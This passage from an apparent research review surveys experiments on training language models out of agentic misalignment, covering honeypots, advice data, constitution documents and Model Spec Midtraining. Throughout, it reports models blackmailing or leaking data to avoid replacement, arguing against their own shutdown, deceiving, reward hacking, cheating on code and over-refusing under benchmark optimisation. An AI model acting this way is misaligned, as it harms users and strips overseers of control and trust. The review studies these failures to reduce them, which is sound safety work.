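For all ten faults, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then used the held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so these benchmarks were no longer an independent test of the chosen methods. They therefore ran a new test with Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The chosen methods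 did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length.

The improvement varied widely. In three-turn audits, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, even though the method used for deception had closed 82% of the headroom on its benchmarks. A fix can therefore transfer and still leave much of the behaviour in place.

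These results are compatible with Anthropic's disappointing result on honeypots, because success on Anthropic's held-out test depended on broader generalisation. Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the scored ones. For instance, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and note that a fix for one may not work for the other. Anthropic's assessment covered many kinds of misconduct besides those in the honeypots. The agents also tried more than 100 methods for most faults and kept the best, which gave them more chances to find one that transferred.

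### The data behind the successful methods

Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Of these, 94% used examples built from templates, 88% used a public dataset, and 74% used responses from the model they were training. The templates had slots for scenarios, kinds of pressure or attacks, and 41% of the methods added an adversarial element to prompts, such as a jailbreak or a false premise. Much of this data amounts to explicit coverage even though it didn't come from the benchmarks, since it puts the model in the kind of situation where it fails and trains it to respond differently.

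The datasets were small, with median sizes ranging from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For most faults, the methods that scored higher had not used more data, but we can't infer from this how adding data would affect a given method.

The best method for deception, for example, began with the model's own answers to neutral questions and trained the model to give the same answers under pressure, such as the offer of a tip for saying what the user wants to hear. Other examples asked the model to continue a text that contained a false statement, and the target response corrected the statement first. These examples fit both "correct false statements" and "contradict every statement". The agent therefore added matching texts that differed only in that the statement was true, and the target response accepted it. The second rule then no longer fitted the data. Of all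 the proposed methods, 55% used matched pairs of some kind. The honeypot experiments had no obvious equivalent, such as the same inbox with a legitimate way for the assistant to protect its goal.

The best proposal from a human researcher for the same fault stayed closer to the failing cases. It sampled the model's responses to each pressured prompt and favoured prompts on which the model contradicted its own belief. The agent's method did better, but the two methods differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether selecting such prompts helps. The agents, unlike the human researchers, could also revise their proposals after seeing results.

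Variety in the benchmarks seems to have mattered too. In a separate experiment, a team of agents received scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on one related benchmark, and it made the model worse on another (−11.9%). The same method closed 69.4% on the agent tasks that served as the held-out test for prompt injection, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have thought the fix was general.

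The researchers repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks, assigning each to a different team of eight agents. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods changed the average score on three unseen refusal benchmarks by no more than 0.03 in either direction. Optimising a single benchmark also favoured models that refused more of everything. On one benchmark, the methods the researchers rejected for over-refusal closed 95.2% of the headroom, compared with 43.1% for the methods they accepted.

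### Data, training objective and side effects

Good data may not be enough if the training method can't use it. For sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to SFT. The best method closed 4.5% of the headroom when the agents could construct any data, and 6.0% when they could only use unmodified public datasets. Adding a KL term, computed against a frozen copy of the original model, raised the figure to 18.7%. Agents with no such restriction reached 26.4%, mostly with methods that also altered the frozen copy's internal activations so that it gave less sycophantic answers to learn from.

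The geometric mean makes SFT look worse than it was on some forms of sycophancy. The two SFT methods closed 37% and 41% of the headroom on one benchmark but barely improved another, which lowered the mean. Each condition was run only once, and the researchers didn't repeat the held-out tests for it. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the weak effect in the first honeypot experiment as the limit of explicit coverage, since that experiment used SFT on filtered responses.

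All ten reported fixes lowered scores on a test of instruction-following, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers had set a rule to reject any fix that damaged general capabilities, but with samples of this size the rule could detect only drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more.

Chen and colleagues did this work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, so it isn't independent of Anthropic, which also produced the honeypot results. They have released their code and benchmarks, and most of the models have open weights, so others can check the work more easily than experiments on Claude. The audits still depend on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as both auditor and judge.

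The agents also worked on larger models, and this time all ten scores came from Petri audits. In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect audit score, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But the agent had tried more than 50 solutions and kept the one that scored best on the audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well the data would do on a held-out test. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their gains would survive extensive RL on other tasks.

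## Can indirect data remove a behaviour they never show?

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also trained models on three kinds of data in which the assistant has nobody to blackmail and nothing to sabotage: chat in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, documents that resemble pretraining text, and harmful chat requests in a more varied format. Each kind reduced misalignment on the honeypots, though the models started from different rates and the size of the gain varied a lot. In an earlier example, OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), fine-tuning GPT-3 on only 80 question-and-answer samples made its outputs fit a chosen set of values better, especially in the larger models.

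### Advice to a user

The advice dataset contains 3 million tokens of chat. In each conversation, the user could reach a reasonable goal by violating a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant gives advice that fits Claude's constitution. SFT on these conversations lowered Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate from 22% to about 1%. Honeypot training needed 28 times as much text to do the same, and its effect didn't carry over to the wider alignment assessment.

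Kutasov and colleagues generated the conversations in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
5. Sample a response with a temporary instruction in the system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
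6. Have Claude read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

The guidance for step 4 was mostly about realism. It included having fewer users introduce themselves by name and avoiding system prompts that credit the model with abilities it can detect it lacks, since the model tends to respond to those by rejecting the premise. The misalignment rate was 2% without step 4, which is within the error bars of the full result, and 19% without step 6.

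So without the final rewrite, the advice barely improved on Sonnet 4's original 22%. The prompts were the same, and the responses already came from a model with an instruction to follow the constitution. Setting these figures beside the honeypot results shows how much depends on the responses:

| Training prompts | Ordinary responses | Responses sampled with a temporary instruction | The same, then rewritten against the constitution |
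|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, about 30M tokens | 15% | 3% | No result reported |
| Advice, 3M tokens | No result reported | 19% | 1% |

The comparison is rough, because the temporary instructions differed and the honeypot datasets were about ten times larger. Still, an instruction was enough to make the honeypot responses useful, but not the advice. This may be because a honeypot requires the assistant to make the same decision that the test measures, so even an unpolished response is somewhat relevant to it. Unpolished advice may just be sensible help with somebody's problem. If so, response quality matters more as the data get further from the failing case.

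The advice data may be more efficient because the user faces the dilemma or because the responses are better. There is no result for honeypot responses rewritten in the same way, so we cannot tell which. Imitation of a more capable model is an unlikely explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues wrote the data with Sonnet 4 itself. They chose it over Opus 4, which was more prone to the misbehaviour.

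They also print an example of the model's reasoning in the blackmail test after training on advice. The model lists five options. It rejects blackmail as manipulative, and rejects telling the leadership about the affair because that would be gossip with no legitimate connection to the decision. It then notes that the chief executive approved the wipe, and complies. Models that blackmailed had often noticed the same facts, so this model differs in how it weighs them, although one example can't show how often it does so. The training data contained no hidden reasoning for the model to copy, because Kutasov and colleagues had turned extended thinking off. The only reasons in the data were those the assistant gave to the user.

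The advice data covers different situations from the blackmail test, but the principles are close because the researchers started from the fault itself. They gave Claude a summary of it, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. The scenarios then tested those principles. A developer would therefore need to know the fault in outline before making similar data, and the result doesn't show that any broad collection of good advice would have stopped the blackmail.

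There is some evidence that ordinary safety data would not have removed the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of their post-training, focused on alignment data, on a Haiku-class model (Anthropic's smaller size). The model's rate of agentic misalignment fell only slightly and levelled off early.

### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original fault to the model falling back on expectations from pretraining wherever its safety training is thin. On this view, Claude treats the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in such a story might. In many science fiction stories, AIs behave worse than Anthropic would like.

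They also considered two other causes: accidental rewards in the safety training, and bad generalisation from the rest of post-training, most of which aims to improve capabilities.

The fallback hypothesis predicts that a model will behave worse when a prompt moves it away from the character that safety training shaped. The test with changed names supports this, because Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. But it still behaved badly quite often under the name Claude, so leaving the Claude character can't be the whole cause. A different name might also make the scenario look more like role-play, so the model could be treating the harm as pretend.

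Kutasov and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by using 14 million tokens of fiction to change what a model expects of AIs, while leaving the rest of its training alone. To generate each story, they showed a base model the constitution, told it that Claude had written stories about superintelligent AI after learning this document, and had it write one that was clearly fictional. They trained one model on the stories and then on a generic set of chat transcripts, and trained a baseline on the transcripts alone. The model trained on the stories had a significantly lower misalignment rate on the honeypots.

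Both models had the same chat data, so better chat responses can't explain this difference. However, the baseline received no neutral documents in place of the stories, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the stories' content from the effect of 14 million more tokens of text.

### Documents about the constitution

The researchers next made documents to teach the constitution itself. They had Claude propose about a hundred types of document and divide them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Claude wrote several documents for each subtype. A new instance of Claude then revised every document, and a final scoring step removed those that didn't fit the constitution. Some documents were supposed to be neutral about the constitution or critical of it, but anything they quoted Claude as saying had to comply with it.

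The same content was less effective as chat. When Kutasov and colleagues turned each document into a user's question and an assistant's answer, the models trained on the chat version did worse on tests of factual recall and hallucination about the constitution. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions. They say they don't fully understand the difference, but suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas the chat version might teach a model that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values.

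Training on a corpus of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. With more emphasis on positive stories, the rate fell from 65% to 19%. It was still falling at 350 million tokens, so more text might lower it further. The gap between this 19% and the 1% from advice doesn't show that documents work less well, because the experiments differed. The document experiments started from a base model with a small amount of chat training and measured only blackmail, while the advice experiments started from the finished Sonnet 4 and averaged three scenarios.

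Of all the data the researchers tried, the furthest from blackmail was a set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which the character shows good "mental health" by setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. The narration describes what the character thinks and feels as it does so. Many of the stories are about ordinary but challenging conversations with users. Adding the set to the earlier documents reduced blackmail and other misalignment on the honeypots by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work too.

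A model could also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions and blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the content. But these models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve all three scores without one causing another. The models also gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so the model may not fully identify with the character in the documents.

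### Tools that nobody needs

In the third experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained an early version of Sonnet 4 with RL on several mixtures of the original environments and new ones. The new environments used the harmful chat requests with unused tools and more varied system prompts.

The model improved faster on the honeypots when the mixture included the new environments. The work's summary describes the reduction in misalignment as substantial, but the detailed results describe the gain as "small but significant", which is the safer description.

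The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the system prompts also changed. Some of them described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable. This probably made the requests harder to refuse, which would give RL more bad responses to penalise. The gain might therefore come as much from the new prompts' difficulty as from their resemblance to an agent's work.

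### What survives reinforcement learning

Documents and SFT come early in post-training, and the RL that follows could undo their effect. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four snapshots of a Haiku-class model:

- a baseline with SFT on generic chat and agent data, mostly mathematics, coding and other harmless uses;
- a model that trained on the constitution documents before the same generic SFT;
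- a model that trained on the documents and then on high-quality conversations about harmlessness;
- a model that trained on the documents and then on high-quality conversations about its own values and beliefs.

All four snapshots went through RL on environments that target harmlessness. Those that were better aligned at the start stayed ahead throughout the run, both in avoiding misaligned behaviour and in showing actively admirable behaviour.

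This RL was a mild test because it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. The researchers chose harmlessness environments because these seemed most likely to reduce misalignment, which also makes the run weak evidence about what originally caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues argue that because alignment improved during RL, even in the baseline, neither the safety training nor the capabilities training was to blame. Their conclusion about safety training is reasonable, but a run limited to harmlessness environments provides little evidence about the effects of capabilities training.

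RL that rewards the wrong behaviour is a harder test. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, SFT and RL to teach a constitution to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. Halfway through this training, the models with the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end the rates were about the same. In another experiment, they used RL to reward cheating on coding tasks. The models with the constitution learned to cheat at coding, but on short text tasks they cheated about half as often as the original model.

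The effects of the constitution training therefore survived in part, mostly outside the behaviour that the later RL rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their own methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it. Khursheed and colleagues also cite OpenAI research in which some effects of document training faded during later training for capabilities.

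Anthropic has used the indirect methods on every released model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment evaluation without training on honeypots, which suggests that the gains can survive a full training run. But Anthropic changed many other things between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and the evaluation covers few situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models that act as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers.

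### Other explanations

The advice result can be explained without the fallback hypothesis. Training on careful responses about a relevant principle could change how Sonnet 4 weighs its options, whatever caused the original fault, and the effect of the final rewrite suggests that this accounts for much of the gain. The stories are better evidence for the hypothesis, although there was no control for the amount of text.

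Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, come closer to supplying that control. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each test question describes a high-stakes situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary web data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Removing most discussion of AI from the data lowered this to 31%, so such text seems to contribute to misaligned choices.

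Tice and colleagues then left the web data unfiltered and added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training text. Documents about AIs that behave badly raised the rate to 51%, while the same amount of text about AIs that behave well lowered it to 9%, so the amount of added text can't explain the difference. Anthropic had earlier reported a preliminary finding that documents that discuss a model's tendency to exploit rewards, but don't demonstrate it, can increase or decrease that behaviour.

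Tice and colleagues' documents were much closer to the test than Anthropic's stories. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents per test question for each kind of behaviour, and each document shows an AI choosing one of the two actions in a similar scenario. That is close to explicit coverage, even though the documents are not prompts. The researchers also wrote no documents for 1,503 questions from other sources. On these, the documents showing good behaviour still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, which is stronger evidence of generalisation. But these questions had the same two-option format, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting on a company's email.

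After the same post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the model with ordinary data 34%. The model with bad documents also did better than the model with ordinary data, though it should have done worse if models simply acted out what they had read about AIs. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

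The stories might also work by strengthening the model's general character. They might improve its picture of AIs in general, or make it more likely to stay in the Claude character when a scenario becomes dramatic. The first would change its behaviour under any name, and the second mainly when it has reason to think it is Claude. Repeating the changed-name test after training on the stories would help to tell these apart, but Kutasov and colleagues report results from that test only for Sonnet 4.

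Some outside evidence suggests that narrow examples can convey a general outlook. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, fine-tuned a helpful-only version of Mistral-7B on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. A constitution based on one ethical theory guided each set of safety responses. The models became safer in categories the researchers had filtered out of the training data, and also tended to endorse statements typical of the theory behind their constitution. These data were less indirect than the advice, though, because training and testing both used harmful requests in chat and only the topic differed.

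Khursheed and colleagues' results count against the idea that a strong character is enough. Their models clearly learned the constitution, which included preferences for certain cheeses and American companies, and almost always chose accordingly. Yet on the agentic misalignment evaluation, two of the three models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, and the third did so about as often. The reasons the constitution gave for its rules made little difference. Their method differed from Anthropic's in that the constitution was short and partly arbitrary, gpt-oss-20b had already been through full post-training, and the researchers trained a small adapter instead of all the parameters. Any of these differences might explain the failure, but the results still show that documents and constitution-guided conversations don't reliably reduce agentic misalignment.

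### Tests outside Anthropic

Other groups have mostly tested parts of the approach. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used RL on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training data, and that the improvements held up under adversarial pressure. This study is perhaps the nearest counterpart to the advice experiment, though it also comes from a developer.

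The evidence on fiction is thinner. *special persona training hyperstition progress report 2* describes an experiment in which Geodesic, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, trained a model on half a billion tokens of stories about wholly benevolent angelic beings. A system prompt then told the model that it was one of them. The report calls the results "mildly positive".

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) puts document training through harder tests. Its models choose which ship to send on a trading run, and can either maximise profit or follow a charter with seven rules. The documents covered all seven rules, but the later fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. Compared with training on the same amount of unrelated text, the charter documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37%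 in the smaller Gemma-3-27B. The content of the documents therefore helped, but many violations remained. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed models obeying these two rules with general descriptions of obeying them.

This test is harder than Anthropic's in one respect. Someone who understands five rules about ships can't work out the other two, whereas a refusal to blackmail follows from principles that appear throughout the constitution and in much human writing. Baines and colleagues chose a fictional world to keep such prior knowledge out. They also acknowledge that their methods may not match those of frontier companies.

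They confirmed Anthropic's finding from Model Spec Midtraining that documents can determine which of two motives a model learns from ambiguous examples. When every fine-tuning example was consistent with both following the charter and seeking profit, GLM-4.5-Air trained on charter documents followed the charter in 90% of test cases where the two conflicted. But changing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favour profit reduced this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

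The effect of the charter documents also depended on the kind of post-training. With SFT on ambiguous examples, they gave a version of Gemma 4 a 34% advantage over the control in following the charter. With RL on the same task and no written reasoning, the advantage was 8%. When the researchers let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then made the profitable choice anyway.

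## Do stated reasons carry further than examples?

Two of Anthropic's results suggest that reasons help good behaviour generalise. Honeypot training lowered misalignment to 3% when the responses reasoned about values, compared with 15% when they didn't. Training on documents about Claude's constitution reduced blackmail, even though the documents contained no honeypots. But in both cases other things changed along with the reasons, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reasons. Later experiments vary the reasons more deliberately.

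### Documents first, demonstrations second

A Model Spec is a document, like Claude's constitution, that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Developers usually fine-tune a model on conversations in which it follows the spec. Li and colleagues' method, Model Spec Midtraining, adds a stage between pretraining and this fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss what the spec requires and why. They hypothesize that demonstrations alone are consistent with more than one principle, and that the documents can show the model which one the developer intends.

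Li and colleagues' simplest test used a set of conversations that express cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A model could learn from these to favour cheap and accessible things, to favour American things, or just to favour certain cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explains the preferences by affordability and another that explains them by pro-American values. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred more affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

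Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the difference must come from the documents. But models trained on the documents and general instruction data, without the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly. A taste for cream cheese has no obvious connection to fashion, so the conversations presumably helped by training the model to act on the value in the documents.

Li and colleagues then used the agentic misalignment evaluation, in which the model can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent its replacement. The spec for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about the model's own end. Li and colleagues mainly compared against models trained without documents, only on conversations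 with chain-of-thought, meaning reasoning written before the answer. Baines and colleagues later reran the evaluation on the models that Li and colleagues released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Baines and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
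| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5-32B in both sets of measurements. For Qwen3-32B, the conversations had already removed most of the misalignment, and the documents reduced it by a further 7 points in the original results and about 3 in the repeat.

Anton de la Fuente and Arthur Conmy, in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the same two Qwen3 models and found that the average rate across two scenarios dropped from 12.3% to 4.3%. The rate for leaking data fell from 20% to 0%, while the rate for murder rose from 4.7% to 8.7%, although with 300 runs per model that rise could be chance. They also warn that these rates depend on which model grades the transcripts and when the tests are run. In one of their comparisons, a gap of 8 points almost vanished when they measured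 both models in the same session. A shift of that size could matter for the Qwen3-32B result, but the Qwen2.5-32B result is much too large to be affected.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Without the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many conversations to reach a similar misalignment rate, and Qwen3-32B needed about 10 times as many when the conversations included reasoning. These ratios don't count the 41 million tokens of documents. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment without documents. Enough demonstrations may therefore work as well without the documents as with them, but when both methods score near zero, the test can't show whether one is still better.

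### Reasons or just more detail?

A spec that explains its rules is also longer and more specific than one that doesn't. To separate the effect of the explanations from the effects of length and specificity, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second added the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules to match the length of the second. They generated the same amount of training data from each spec.

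Adding subrules and adding explanations both reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. Explanations worked better against one fault, in which the model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. A rule is presumably harder to reinterpret this way once the model has learned what the rule is for.

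Stating a rule without demonstrating it can fail completely. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4 and trained models on documents describing its rules. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that demonstrated four of these rules, such as ending each line with a double semicolon, and left out four others, such as a third truth value. At every model size, the models got better at the demonstrated rules and worse at the others, which surprised the researchers. This is a harder case than a refusal to blackmail, because arbitrary syntax rules have no underlying reasons from which a model could infer the missing ones. But it still shows that fine-tuning on part of a specification can make a model worse at following the rest.

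When Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good conversations with ones that violated the spec, they also found Li and colleagues' method less robust than the original results suggested. They had to reconstruct the training code and generate the bad conversations themselves, which may account for some of the difference.

Using the method on a commercial model was also difficult. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes adapting it for Gemini 3 Flash, with a list of good traits as the spec. The team spent many weeks without a positive result from documents, and the training often damaged the model's capabilities. Later, fine-tuning on chat improved results on all four safety tests, by mild to significant amounts. The documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the gain from chat.

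### Boxes, spiders and shutdowns

De la Fuente and Conmy compared reasons and examples in a minimal experiment. They had GPT-4.1 write 150 simple mathematics problems with short solutions ending in a boxed answer, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on these. They then asked the model about gifts, food, technical problems and other topics outside mathematics, and counted the boxed answers. In the other conditions, they added one fixed sentence to the start of every training response and left the solutions unchanged.

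| Sentence at the start of each training response | Non-mathematics answers boxed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with no training signal on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other unrelated sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

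The first two rows suggest that examples alone teach a habit specific to mathematics, and that stating the policy makes it general. But the policy's content doesn't explain the whole effect. An irrelevant sentence about a larger set of problems, which never mentions boxes, raised the rate from about 10% by 52 points, compared with 84 for the policy. De la Fuente and Conmy say they can't explain this, but suggest that the sentence may encourage the model to treat any prompt as a problem with a formatted answer.

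Alternatively, the sentence may act as a cue. Every training response that contained it also ended in a box, so a model that begins its gift advice with the same sentence may go on to box the answer. This would explain why every sentence helped a little, but not why one added more than four times as much boxing as another.

The policy still did 32 points better than the best irrelevant sentence, so its content matters. But comparing responses with reasons to responses without them can exaggerate how much it matters. Anthropic's honeypot result may have this problem, because it had no control with irrelevant text of a similar kind. The cheese experiment is less likely to, because both models trained on the same sort of documents and only the explanation differed.

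De la Fuente and Conmy also tried two richer behaviours on another small model, Qwen3.5-4B. In the animal-welfare experiment, the model learned from 2,500 answers to everyday questions involving animals, such as whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outside. GPT-4.1 first wrote the answers following a short constitution about the capacity to suffer, then rewrote them to make the moral reasons more explicit. It also produced a "stripped" version that kept the advice but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones, such as moving the spider outside to avoid mess.

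On 200 new prompts, models trained on the first answers or the rewrites expressed more concern for animals than the original model or the one trained on stripped answers. They didn't bring animals into questions about coding or general science. But the judge scored answers on concern for animal welfare, which stripping had removed from the training data. The model trained on stripped answers might have recommended kindness to spiders just as often and still scored lower. The experiment shows that training on moral reasons makes a model give moral reasons, but it doesn't show whether this training changes the model's advice.

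The self-preservation experiment trained the model to argue against its own shutdown. Each training example was a single question and answer, while the test consisted of 36 scenarios in which another model talked to it for up to eight turns. In one, the trained model worked at a university help desk during a move to a new system, and kept recommending that the university keep it available even though the user only wanted a short incident note. The rewrites again had the strongest effect. But here the stripped answers still recommended keeping the AI running and listed what the users would lose, and mainly dropped the first-person wish to continue. De la Fuente and Conmy acknowledge that this compares two kinds of reasons rather than reasons with no reasons.

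### Why a reason might help

A model may learn from a stated reason how widely to apply a rule. The boxed solutions fit both "box every answer" and "box answers to mathematics problems", and the word "always" in the policy excludes the narrower rule. Cheese documents that name the general value behind a preference likewise show how widely it applies. Text can also restrict generalisation. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026) used documents to give a made-up tag a meaning, then trained the model on risky advice under that tag, written in German, in verse or in another distinctive style. The style spread to answers without the tag, but the documents suppressed the spread of misalignment.

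A model can apply a trait too broadly when the training data leave the trait's limits unclear. Google DeepMind trained Gemini on examples in which it sensibly asked for clarification, and the model began to ask for clarification even when given "What is 1+1?" The traits document that later worked best also explained when not to follow a trait, though the team didn't test the effect of that explanation separately.

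Scope can't be the whole explanation, because the irrelevant sentences name no rule and still increased boxing. A more direct test would be to train a model with a sentence that limits boxing to mathematics and check whether it also boxes other answers. De la Fuente and Conmy tried something similar without training by starting the responses of six open-weight models with instructions such as "box math only". All six boxed more answers in the categories an instruction named, but some still boxed mathematics answers when the instruction excluded them.

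The model may instead write out the reason when it answers and then stay consistent with it. The best evidence is the boxing run with no training signal on the boxed answer. That model probably learned to write the policy sentence and then boxed its answer to be consistent with it. Starting a response with the policy sentence at test time also made a box more likely. In another run, on Qwen3.5-4B, the researchers put the policy sentence anywhere in the first five sentences of the response, and the model still boxed about 96% of non-mathematics answers. The box comes at the end, though, so the policy sentence would usually still come before it.

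It remains unclear why the sentence generalised. Both the sentence and the box appeared only with mathematics problems in training, yet the model seems to have carried the sentence over to gifts and food when it mostly failed to carry over the box alone.

The honeypot results may also come partly from models staying consistent with reasons they have written, since a model that has just explained why blackmail is wrong is probably less likely to commit it. This explanation fits Model Spec Midtraining less well. On both Qwen models, documents followed by conversations without written reasoning worked better than conversations with reasoning but no documents. Those models could still have reasoned in the documents' terms during the test. But a model that writes down a reason doesn't always act on it, and Baines and colleagues saw their model quote the charter and then choose profit.

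The text may also change what the model believes about its own character. In the self-preservation experiment, the behaviour was strongest when the training answers expressed a first-person wish to continue. The cheese experiment fits this explanation and the one about scope equally well, because a Model Spec describes the model's own values. Training on documents that attribute the same preferences and reasons to another AI would help separate the two explanations.

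However, a model that knows the description may not act on it. Google DeepMind's early models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. OpenAI also tested the idea on a model similar to its o4-mini, using about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

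On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. On most of the chat tests, the models trained on the two kinds of documents performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained without them. On tests of the models as agents, the three averages didn't differ significantly. As with Tice and colleagues' post-trained models, the documents about bad AIs didn't make behaviour worse on these tests. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. The exception was blackmail, where the model trained on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples. A belief about character may therefore matter in some situations. However, these documents were fictional scenarios, not explanations of the model's own spec, so the result is only indirect evidence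 about Li and colleagues' method.

### Losing the behaviour again

Later training can erase a learned behaviour even when the training is unrelated to it. De la Fuente and Conmy took the two released Qwen3-32B models, one trained with the documents and one without, and continued SFT on generic instructions with answers that the original Qwen3-32B had written. Both models' misalignment rates rose again. At the worst point, the model trained without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, and the one trained with them had lost 39%. If alignment training had lowered a rate from 40% to 10%, these losses would bring it back up to about 36% and 22%, respectively.

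Both models got better at GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so a developer who checked only capabilities after this training would have seen an improvement. The comparison used one training run per model. The model that held up better had also trained on much more text about the spec, so its durability could come from the amount of text as easily as from the reasons in it.

GPQA accuracy had room to recover because the alignment training had lowered it. After SFT on conversations whose reasoning and answers Claude had written, accuracy fell from about 70% to 46%, partly because the model often failed to give a final answer. The small experiments showed a similar drop. Reasons rewritten by GPT-4.1 produced stronger concern for animals and stronger self-preservation than reasons rewritten by the small model itself, but they reduced GPQA accuracy more.

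Mixing the two kinds of data from the start avoided most of this damage. De la Fuente and Conmy combined 9,963 of the Claude-written examples with 2,956 generic ones that Qwen3-32B itself had answered. The model scored 69% on GPQA and had a misalignment rate of 4%, so the low rate doesn't depend on the loss of capability. In an earlier run that added the generic examples only after the alignment training, GPQA recovered to 71%, but misalignment returned to 41%, about the same as in the original model. During later training, the behaviour eroded more when the researchers kept adjusting the small adapter they had used for the alignment training than when they merged it into the model and trained a new one.

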